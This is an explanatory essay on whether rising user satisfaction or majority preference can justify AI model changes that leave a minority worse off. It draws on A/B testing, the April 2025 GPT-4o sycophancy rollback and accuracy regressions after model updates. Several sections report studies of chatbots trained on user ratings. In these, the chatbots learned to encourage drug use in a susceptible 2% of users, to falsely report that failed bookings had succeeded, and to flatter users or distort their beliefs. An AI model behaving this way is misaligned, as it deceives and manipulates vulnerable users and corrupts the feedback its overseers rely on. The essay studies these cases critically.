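# Can user satisfaction or majority preference justify a model change that leaves a minority worse off?

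## When a model change helps most users and harms some

A model change means replacing, retraining or withdrawing a machine-learning model that people already use. Hospitals change the models that rank emergency patients by risk, and streaming services change the models that recommend films. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, released five major updates to its model GPT-4o in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

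*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces how OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when GPT-5 came out, restored it when users protested, and retired it in February 2026. Wu collected 61,846 posts from X under the hashtag #keep4o. The posts leave little doubt that some users felt they had lost something, but they can't be used to estimate what share of users were unhappy, since people who didn't care had no reason to post.

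A company can give two reasons for making a model change that harms some users. Under the *satisfaction criterion*, it may make the change if average user satisfaction rises. Under the *majority criterion*, it may make the change if more users prefer the new model than the old one. Either criterion can be met while a minority ends up worse off. Here, a minority is any group of fewer than half of users, whether or not its members share a demographic trait.

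### A/B tests and training on feedback

The evidence for both claims usually comes from an A/B test. The company gives the new model to randomly chosen users, leaves the others on the old one, and compares the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the model. The difference between the groups' mean outcomes is the average effect. OpenAI runs small A/B tests before a launch and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

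Netflix runs thousands of A/B tests a year, and firms like it use standing rules to turn the results into launch decisions. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes these rules. The simplest is to launch whichever version has the largest effect on one chosen measure, such as long-term retention or revenue. Some firms add guardrails, which block a launch that makes a second measure worse, such as the number of app crashes. But if that number is computed over all users, it can hold steady while crashes double for one group and fall slightly for everyone else. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026) also treats the average effect as the decision criterion. Judging a change by user satisfaction is therefore close to what the industry already does, except that firms often aim for revenue or retention and use satisfaction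 as a proxy.

An average can stay the same while some users gain and others lose. Suppose 50% of users click under the old version and 50% click under the new one. Kallus (2022) points out in *What's the Harm?* that this result is equally consistent with a change that affected nobody and a change that led half of the users to start clicking and the other half to stop.

User reactions can also shape a model earlier, during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used the heart emoji that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. They trained a reward model (a second model that scores outputs) to predict how likely a reply was to earn a heart. They then trained the chatbot to produce replies that scored well on a mix of this heart score and separate scores for helpfulness and safety. An A/B test then gave users one of three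 variants, trained with no weight on the heart score, a small weight or three times that weight. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the small weight and 28% with the large one, but the helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%, so choosing by hearts alone would have favoured the variant with the lowest helpfulness score.

### Satisfaction, preference and welfare

Satisfaction is what users report, for example by leaving a heart. Preference is what they choose, such as which of two answers they pick or whether they come back tomorrow. Welfare is how well their lives go for them, and a user is worse off if their welfare is lower than under the old model. Whether they like or dislike the new model doesn't settle whether they are worse off.

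How much satisfaction, choice and welfare differ depends partly on what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides the main theories into three. Hedonists think welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, desire theorists think it is getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists think it is having certain goods in one's life, such as friendship or achievement. A satisfaction score comes closest to welfare on the hedonist view, though a rating of one conversation covers only a few minutes of a life. A free choice comes closest on the desire view, and neither is very close on the objective-list view.

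People who build AI systems often skip this question. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences are an inadequate substitute for values and are not the most basic part of what matters.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some participants got a warm, relationship-seeking version and others a cool, formal one.

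- *Satisfaction:* participants rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. The gap was 11 points in the first session and 4 by the twentieth.
- *Preference:* the warm versions raised people's stated intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points.
- *Welfare:* on standard scales of depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being, the warm versions made no discernible difference.

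Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more, judging by their sadness when conversations ended, while liking it less. A one-day A/B test would have favoured the warm model by a wide margin.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that did not automatically take their side. Participants who used the flattering model rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again, but they were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the quarrel. These results show what participants said they would do, not whether their relationships suffered.

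### What users lose, and which users

The most obvious way a model change can harm some users is by making more errors for them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six language model updates and found that average accuracy can rise while answers to individual questions get worse. In medicine, the added errors can fall on a particular group of patients. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) used records of 78,475 emergency visits to simulate adding laboratory results to a model that predicts hospital admission. Only some patients have laboratory results three hours after arrival. After the update, an alert list of the riskiest fifth of visits caught more admitted patients overall. But it caught 4.2% of the admitted patients without results, compared with 18.8% when the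 model was simply retrained on the old data sources. Patients with results now scored higher and displaced those without them. Records from a second hospital gave nearly the same figures.

A model change can also disrupt users' routines, because people write instructions and build software around how one version behaves, and the next may respond differently. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured this for programs that use a language model to grade search results. Under one standard set of instructions, moving from Meta's Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 made 6.7% of the previously correct judgments wrong. Moving back would have made 21.8% wrong, so the upgrade was worthwhile, but it still broke the tool for anyone who depended on the 6.7%.

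Losing a companion is harder to classify. Wu found that people's reasons for keeping GPT-4o included the value of a relationship built up over long use, and cites earlier work on the closure of Soulmate AI, a companion app whose loss some users described as a death. Yet OpenAI had listed a fall in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, which suggests that a user who mourned GPT-4o might be better off without it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) gives this view some support, finding that sustained heavier use of AI companions was associated with lower well-being later. But the effects were tiny (0.02 to 0.03 in standardised units) and the study was observational, so it is weak evidence that a grieving user has lost nothing.

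Finally, a change can expose users to harm. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to ChatGPT within days because it had made the model flatter people and encourage impulsive acts. Such harm can fall unevenly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users, of whom as few as 2% were gullible or over-dependent. In therapy-style conversations, the trained model encouraged drug use or violence in the susceptible 2% and gave everyone else sensible advice. Other language models played the users, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often. Still, the result is awkward for both user satisfaction and majority preference as criteria, because the harmed users themselves gave the thumbs-up.

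The users harmed by a model change often have little in common. Some are in a fragile state. Others merely use the model in an unusual way or at an unusual moment, like the patient still waiting for a blood test result. *Beyond ATE* (2025) gives the example of an interface that speeds up expert users and drives away newcomers.

Language groups are the most familiar case, and the evidence about them is mixed. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) tested a drastic form of compression, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, grew 1.35-fold for English and 4.37-fold for Arabic. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no such disparity with another compression method. Smaller languages have gained most over successive model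 releases. In *M-GATE* (2026), average translation scores rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for languages with little training text and from 0.82 to 0.85 for large languages. Differences within a language are harder to see. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) studied ten model families that replied to everyone in much the same standard English. It found that training had still shifted all ten towards matching prestigious spellings over stigmatised ones. Belonging to a small group is therefore a reason to check for a loss, but does not prove that there was one.

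### A numerical example

Suppose a service has 1,000 users, each at a welfare level of 20 under the old model. In three cases, a new model raises the welfare of 900 users by 1 point each and lowers that of the other 100, by 5 points each in the first case, 8 in the second and 12 in the third. In a fourth case, 600 users lose 1 point each and 400 gain 5. Assume that users prefer the model under which they fare better, and that satisfaction scores track welfare exactly.

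| Gains | Losses | Mean change | Majority criterion | Satisfaction criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 gain 1 | 100 lose 5 | +0.4 | Allows | Allows |
| 900 gain 1 | 100 lose 8 | +0.1 | Allows | Allows |
| 900 gain 1 | 100 lose 12 | −0.3 | Allows | Forbids |
| 400 gain 5 | 600 lose 1 | +1.4 | Forbids | Allows |

In the first row, the 900 users gain a total of 900 points and the other 100 lose 500, for a net gain of 400 points, or a mean of +0.4 per user. The mean stays positive as long as each of the 100 loses less than 9 points. The majority criterion has no such limit, because the vote would still be 900 to 100 however much the 100 lost.

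The two criteria give different results in the last two rows, so an argument for one is not an argument for the other. Defenders of the majority criterion have to explain why the size of a loss should not matter, and defenders of the satisfaction criterion have to explain why a point gained by one person makes up for a point lost by another. A company that cites whichever criterion favours it can justify the change in all four rows.

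A user is *worse off* if her welfare is lower than it was under the old model, and *worst off* if it is the lowest of anyone's, whatever the cause. In the first three rows, the same users are both, since everyone starts at 20 and the losers end at the bottom, at 15, 12 or 8. If the 100 had started at 40, a loss of 5 would have left them worse off but still far above the other 900. An objection on behalf of people who lose and an objection on behalf of people who have least would then concern different people.

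These simple numbers depend on the assumption that a unit of welfare means the same for everyone. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) observes that researchers routinely average life-satisfaction scores on this assumption and rarely justify it. Any use of the satisfaction criterion in practice has the same problem.

### What an answer has to settle

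Measures of user satisfaction can miss the preferences of people a model change affects. Meta's users put a heart on roughly one message in a thousand, so a criterion based on hearts relies on a small and probably unusual set of reactions. If the 100 users who lose out in the third row leave, a survey of the remaining users will show a mean gain of 1 point. Some of the people with the most at stake are not users, such as the emergency patient, who never sees the risk model, and the other party to the quarrel, who never talked to the flattering chatbot.

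The criteria also differ in how much weight they give each person's preference. The majority criterion gives everyone one vote, while the satisfaction criterion weights each person's preference by the size of their gain or loss. A third criterion could give losses, or just the losses of people who are already badly off, more weight than gains of the same size.

Finally, whether users are "worse off" depends on what the new model is compared with. The usual comparison is the old model, but that model may not remain available for long, and keeping a model up to date has effects of its own. Siddappa and colleagues compared their update with ordinary retraining for this reason, since retraining alone changes the results for some patients. There may also be better changes available than the one proposed. If the company in the example can leave the 100 users on the old model and move only the 900,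 nobody loses and the mean rises by 0.9. Compared with that option, even the mildest version of the proposed change, which raises the mean by 0.4, is hard to defend.

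## What user satisfaction scores measure and what they miss

To apply the satisfaction criterion, a company has to measure satisfaction. Chatbot companies use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two replies, return visits and surveys.

### Who produces the scores

Few users press the thumbs buttons, just as few of Meta's users leave hearts. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant called Cider Chat for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 exchanges, or 0.6%, and only 2% of their conversations included a rating. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) says frustrated people press the thumbs-down, but wonders who regularly presses the thumbs-up. He quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter and agree) arises when the person who wrote the prompt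 also rates the answer.

Researchers can also look for approval in users' follow-up messages, which covers far more conversations but has its own bias. In the public chat logs studied in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), follow-up messages often contained complaints and seldom praise. The prompts that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than average, so some of the praise may have come from users who were pleased that the model complied with a toxic request.

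In a side-by-side comparison, a user sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. Users who close the window without picking are not counted. The choice shows which reply the user liked better but not by how much, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. In this respect, side-by-side choices are more like votes than satisfaction scores.

Return visits cover everyone who uses the product, because users don't have to submit a rating. OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track them, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) treats a return visit as a sign that the product is useful, but acknowledges that less time in the product often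 means it worked. However, return visits don't distinguish usefulness from dependence. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, but a company that measured satisfaction by daily visits would still classify this group as its most satisfied users.

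Researchers can use surveys to ask users directly about loneliness or regret, and OpenAI and MIT analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. But surveys miss users who don't respond and those who have left.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models to write replies that score well on a weighted set of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lambert's explanation is that training on several rewards increases whichever is easiest to raise, and that the score from a model predicting users' ratings was probably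 easy to raise.

Engineers produced many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH did best in the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. As far as OpenAI could measure, HH met both the satisfaction and majority criteria.

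Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, disagreed. One member said that HH felt off, and the team found it too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers found the behaviour slightly off, but that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its pre-launch checks, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

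OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good, even though testers were uneasy about it, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started almost at once. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

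The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who noticed the flattery and hated it. People who believed the flattery had much less reason to complain. Lambert also says the new model may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If he is right, the A/B test may have measured the average correctly, and OpenAI's mistake was to launch the model based on that average.

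In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and admitted that a single default could not suit all of its 500 million weekly users. In a fuller account in May, it promised that concerns about behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or personality, could block a launch even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. This amounts to no longer treating satisfaction as a sufficient reason for a model change, though OpenAI still decides when a concern is serious enough to block a launch.

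GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic. It dated from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. OpenAI still kept GG as the default for hundreds of millions of people because it was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how much harm HH did, because HH was the default for only a few days, while many of the troubling conversations continued through the spring and summer. They also can't show how many of these people would have had a crisis without a chatbot.

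### Groups too small for an average

Six months later, OpenAI published estimates of how many users might be at risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three figures for the users active in a given week:

- 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.
- 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
- 0.15% showed signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

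For 800 million weekly users, the first figure is equivalent to 560,000 people and each of the others to 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

The estimates are rough because these signs are so rare that even a small error rate among healthy users produces a large number of false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would flag about 400,000 people a week. OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve. Clinicians who judged whether the model's individual replies in such conversations were good agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Some mental health professionals interviewed by the Times thought OpenAI was understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking.

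The figures describe how common these signs were among users. They don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because psychosis and suicidal thoughts occur in any large population. OpenAI published the estimates after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default and gave no matching figures for the weeks before and after the April update, so they don't show how many people the update harmed either.

They do show how small a seriously vulnerable group can be, and an average is almost useless for detecting harm to so few people. Suppose a company runs an A/B test with 100,000 users on each model. About 70 users on each model would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the new model turns all 70 of its vulnerable users from satisfied to dissatisfied and affects nobody else, the share of satisfied users falls by 0.07 percentage points. But if about half of all users are satisfied, chance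 alone typically produces a gap of about 0.2 points between two groups of 100,000. The company would need roughly eight million users on each model to have a good chance of noticing the drop. Even then, if the new model also turned 100 other users in each 100,000 from dissatisfied to satisfied, the overall share of satisfied users would rise.

Real tests are at an even greater disadvantage because they depend on users who leave ratings. If each of the 70 had one conversation and rated as rarely as Cider Chat's users, one or two would leave a rating.

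More data would solve the noise problem, but the satisfaction criterion would still allow the change. In the earlier example, 10,000 users each start at a welfare level of 20. If seven of them lose welfare and the other 9,993 gain 1 point each, the mean change stays positive until each of the seven loses more than about 1,400 points. Even if all seven fell from 20 to 0, the mean gain would barely shrink.

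### Predicting the satisfaction of a minority

Because ratings are sparse, researchers train models to predict satisfaction from the text of a conversation. These predictions can work well for most users and badly for the rest. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) used 1,300 conversations in which people sought emotional support by text. The help-seekers rated their supporter from one to five stars after every two messages. The minority consisted of help-seekers who gave four or five stars in at most 60% of their ratings, and it accounted for 18.6% of conversations.

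A single model trained on everyone was bad at identifying the minority's low ratings. Its F1 score was 0.29, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of low ratings the model found with the share of its low-rating predictions that were correct. Using a separate model for each group raised the score to 0.80.

That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the minority consists by definition of people who often give low ratings, and a separate model can do well by predicting low ratings more often. Consistent with this, F1 for the minority's high ratings fell from 0.53 to 0.46, and F1 for the majority's few low ratings fell from 0.21 to 0.08. When Fu and colleagues trained a single model to serve both groups, the gains were smaller and less consistent. In one set-up, F1 for low ratings across all users rose from 0.27 to 0.36. In another, the new method did slightly worse than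 standard training.

The ratings are more useful to a company planning a model change. The majority gave four or five stars to 94% of comforting replies and 91% of practical ones, such as questions and suggestions. The minority gave four or five stars to 44% and 33%. If a company replaced a comforting model with a practical one, most users might hardly notice, while the already dissatisfied minority might lose considerably more. The comparison is only suggestive, because supporters may have turned to practical advice at harder points in a conversation.

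### When harmed users give good ratings

A company could collect a rating from every user, analyse each group separately and still miss some of the harm, because some users are pleased with responses that harm them. In a study by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to encourage drug use among the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem, as the chatbot scored the same as before training. Making the susceptible group smaller didn't offer much protection either. A model that can tell users apart gets the highest average rating by giving each type of user whatever that type rewards, so it can exploit a small group without lowering its ratings from everyone else.

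Users don't need to be fragile for this to happen. In another of the simulations, a booking tool failed and users gave bad ratings to a chatbot that admitted the failure. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, which they couldn't check. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them.

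Training a chatbot on real people in this way would be costly and ethically dubious, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence from real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. A language model sorted 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by whether Claude might be distorting the user's beliefs, making moral judgments on the user's behalf or taking over personal decisions. A severe risk of distorted beliefs, such as Claude confirming that the user was the victim of a plot, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. This is close to OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania, though the two figures measure different things.

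The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than conversations in general. Ratings dropped only when users had noticed the harm. They stayed above average even when the user had visibly adopted a false belief, but fell well below average when users had acted on Claude's words in ways that went against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it.

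Sharma and colleagues can't say how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Their test of a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies was more reassuring than the simulations. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgment, and choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest made this behaviour neither much more nor much less common. A company that optimises for more than raw approval can therefore avoid the extreme results of the simulations, but its reward model won't necessarily remove the problem.

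### Ratings before and after the outcome

A rating at the end of a conversation partly reflects the outcome the user expects. To test the effect of showing raters an outcome first, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a shopping chatbot. One learned from ratings made right after the conversation, and the other from ratings made after the rater had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model gave the ratings in both cases.

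Two hundred people then shopped with one chatbot or the other. Each had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. They decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could keep the product or return it. The researchers scored each decision at −1 if the product failed the requirement, 0 if the person bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

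| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would see no real difference between the chatbots, or would slightly prefer the one that misled its customers. Among people who used that chatbot, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the first rating and the value of the decision.

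Participants in the study learned the right answer, a fact about a product, within minutes. Companies seldom have this advantage. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a marriage, for example, may wait years for the outcome and will never see what would have happened otherwise.

### Informed and adapted preferences

The shoppers' first rating reflected their *actual* preference, and their second came closer to an *informed* one. The economist John Harsanyi similarly distinguished manifest preferences, which show in what people do, from true preferences, which people would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. Many philosophers who think welfare is getting what one wants count only informed wants. Someone who wanted an 8K screen and was tricked into buying a worse one hasn't got what she wanted, even if she was pleased when she bought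 it.

A defender of the satisfaction criterion could therefore amend it to allow a change if average *informed* satisfaction rises. This handles the shopping chatbot well. But nobody can observe informed satisfaction directly, so the company, which usually wants the change to go ahead, has to estimate it. The amendment also works better for false beliefs than for altered values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might misinform her about the forest, which better information would correct. But it might also press her, without her noticing, into caring less about forests, and then her judgment wouldn't really be hers even if she had all the facts.

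Preferences can also adapt to poor options. The philosopher Jon Elster named this problem after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A person may rate an AI companion very highly because they have nobody else to talk to. Sharma and colleagues found that in about a quarter of conversations showing moderate or severe dependence on Claude, the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected.

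Expectations can adapt in the same way. Users whose language a model has always handled badly may be content with a mediocre answer, while users accustomed to excellent answers may complain about a good one. Two groups could then report equal satisfaction while receiving very unequal service, and a group that has stopped expecting much might barely react if its service got worse.

None of this justifies ignoring an adapted preference. If the problem with the lonely user's preference is that she had so little to choose from, the company makes that problem worse by taking the companion away, because her other options stay as poor as they were.

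### Is it paternalistic to discount a good rating?

Some people will find it condescending to discount users' ratings, because adults can decide what is good for them and the company would be substituting its judgment for theirs. OpenAI's staff had this argument in 2020 about Replika, an app that used the company's technology to create AI companions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some employees thought the arrangement was too risky for emotionally vulnerable people, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted.

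The objection is weak for the shoppers. They liked the chatbot because it had misled them, and most of its buyers changed their minds once they knew the truth. Even John Stuart Mill, who wrote the classic attack on paternalism, *On Liberty* (1859), thought it acceptable to stop a person from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since he did not want to fall into the river. Discounting a rating based on a false claim interferes much less, because it stops nobody from doing anything.

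Many users with delusions, however, never change their minds. Sharma and colleagues found that most of the users they identified as having adopted distorted beliefs kept them, even after some had lost money or ended relationships. A company can't appeal to these users' later judgment, but it can point out that their beliefs are false (no one is following them, for example) and that illness has probably impaired the judgment that the objection asks everyone to respect. Few defenders of personal freedom would treat a thumbs-up from someone in a psychotic episode as decisive.

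Flattery is a harder case. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a real quarrel with the flattering model came away 25% more convinced that they were right. The effect held across personalities, demographic groups and attitudes to AI, so a company can't solve the problem by protecting only the most gullible users. The 2026 version in *Science* brought the total to three experiments with 2,405 people and confirmed that a single conversation could have this effect. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users know these models flatter them. According to Fortune (2026), he added that the replies affect them anyway, which suggests that a warning label would achieve little.

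Still, unlike the deceived shopper, a user may know that a chatbot flatters her and want it to. If the flattery harmed only her own character, respect for her choice would be a strong reason to leave the chatbot as it is. But it also harms the other person in the quarrel, who is less likely to get an apology, and protecting that person isn't paternalistic.

The objection is strongest for a stable adult who enjoys a warm chatbot and understands what it is. Some of the users who missed GPT-4o complained that GPT-5 was colder. Clinicians found that the October version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations, but that improvement does little for someone who was never in difficulty. OpenAI has since let customers choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly", which seems to respect their preferences but was also good for business.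 In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and circulated a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

This user has a claim to choose for herself, but even that claim doesn't support the satisfaction criterion. A company that picks one default model by average rating chooses for everyone, including the 70 people in every 100,000 for whom the model may be dangerous.

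## How to find out who loses from a change

To find out who loses from a model change, a company has to look at the individual results behind the average. New errors are the easiest losses to find, because the company can give the old and new models the same question and compare their answers.

### Counting new errors

A *negative flip* is an input that the old model handled correctly and the new model gets wrong. The *negative flip rate* is the share of inputs that flip this way. Some researchers divide by all inputs, and others divide only by those the old model got right, which gives a higher figure.

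Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. The new model may have corrected a quarter of the old model's errors and made no new ones, or it may have corrected all of them and made new errors on 15% of inputs. New errors could therefore occur on anywhere from 0 to 15% of all inputs, which is up to about 19% of the inputs that the old model got right.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* counted flips in small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, using two tests each of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Apart from the jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3, which replaced a much weaker model, the updates turned between 2.6% and 55.2% of previously correct answers into errors. Some of the results were:

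| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | +2.1 | 29.3% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | +14.2 | 24.7% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Competition mathematics (MATH) | +1.8 | 55.2% |

The change in accuracy is a poor guide to how many correct answers a model loses. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by nearly seven times as much as Qwen's, yet Gemma lost almost as large a share of its correct answers. When Qwen's accuracy rose by 2.1 points, about 430 of the 3,000 answers went from wrong to right and 365 went from right to wrong. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

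Some of these flips matter less than they seem to. On multiple-choice questions, the old model had given most of the lost answers with low confidence, so many may have been lucky guesses. The 55.2% comes from a model that had originally solved only 449 problems. In mathematics and programming, though, the old model's confidence predicted much less well which answers would flip, so luck explains less there.

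A company often doesn't know the right answers to its users' questions, so the researchers also looked for warning signs in the models' behaviour. On multiple-choice questions, the best sign was low confidence in the new model's answer. They tested it on MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had got right. Given one question that the new model got wrong and one that it still got right, the sign identified the wrong answer 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the researchers needed an answer key to select those questions. Across all questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%.

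Flip rates are also shares of questions rather than of people. Suppose 1,000 users ask 100 questions each, and a change raises accuracy from 80% to 85% by correcting errors on 10% of questions and adding errors on 5%. If both are spread evenly, every user gets ten corrections and five new errors, so nobody loses on balance. If all the new errors fall on the same 100 users and all the corrections go to the others, those 100 users' accuracy drops from 80% to 30%. To tell these cases apart, the company has to record who asked each question, or at least what kind of question it was.

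### Losses that users don't notice

Users whose accuracy dropped to 30% would probably complain, but smaller losses can go unnoticed. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a diagnosis model with 95% accuracy and finds it most helpful with her older patients. An update raises overall accuracy to 98% but adds errors for older patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she keeps trusting the model's diagnoses for them.

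Microsoft also tested the idea on people who worked with an AI adviser on a simplified assembly-line task. When a more accurate adviser replaced the original but made errors in cases where people had learned to trust the original, the human-AI team did worse. This means a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions, and in a hospital the people harmed would be patients. The task was artificial, so we can't infer from it how large the effect would be there.

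Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a related problem called *update opacity*, in which even an expert can't tell why a model's output for the same input changed between versions. A doctor might enter identical details for two patients, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses. The second diagnosis could be a correction or a new error. Hatherley expects some users to defer to the new version because they are mentally exhausted or assume that newer means better. Users may also take longer to relearn when to trust the model, and make avoidable mistakes in the meantime.

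One objection is that human experts change their minds too, and that medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley replies that a colleague can explain why her advice has changed, whereas a model can't, and that a single model may affect millions of decisions. This reply is stronger for colleagues than for guidelines, which can't answer questions either and also affect a great many patients. But the comparison with guidelines doesn't show that update opacity is harmless, because unexplained changes to guidelines can cause problems too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, advice on protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, and many doctors became confused and distrustful.

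Release notes seldom show who loses from a change. Microsoft's notes on a 2022 update to its image-recognition service listed only "general performance and AI quality improvements" (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024, *Model ChangeLists*). Developers could issue fuller "update cards" describing changes in training data, accuracy and known biases. But these wouldn't tell a doctor which version to believe when two versions disagree about a patient, and nobody could keep them up to date for a model that changes every other day.

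A company could also publish a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct outputs that the new model keeps. This equals one minus the negative flip rate, calculated on the inputs the old model got right. A score of 99% would not reassure the doctor if the missing 1% all concerned older patients.

### Why an A/B test can't count the losers

A company can run two models on the same question, but it can't observe how the same user would fare over the same month with each. An A/B test gives each user only one model, so it can't show how the change affected any particular user. It can still show the average effect, because the average among users who kept the old model is a good estimate of what the others would have averaged with it.

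The *fraction negatively affected* is the share of users whose outcome is worse under the new model than it would have been under the old. Kallus proved that, except in special cases, even unlimited A/B data can only narrow this share to a range.

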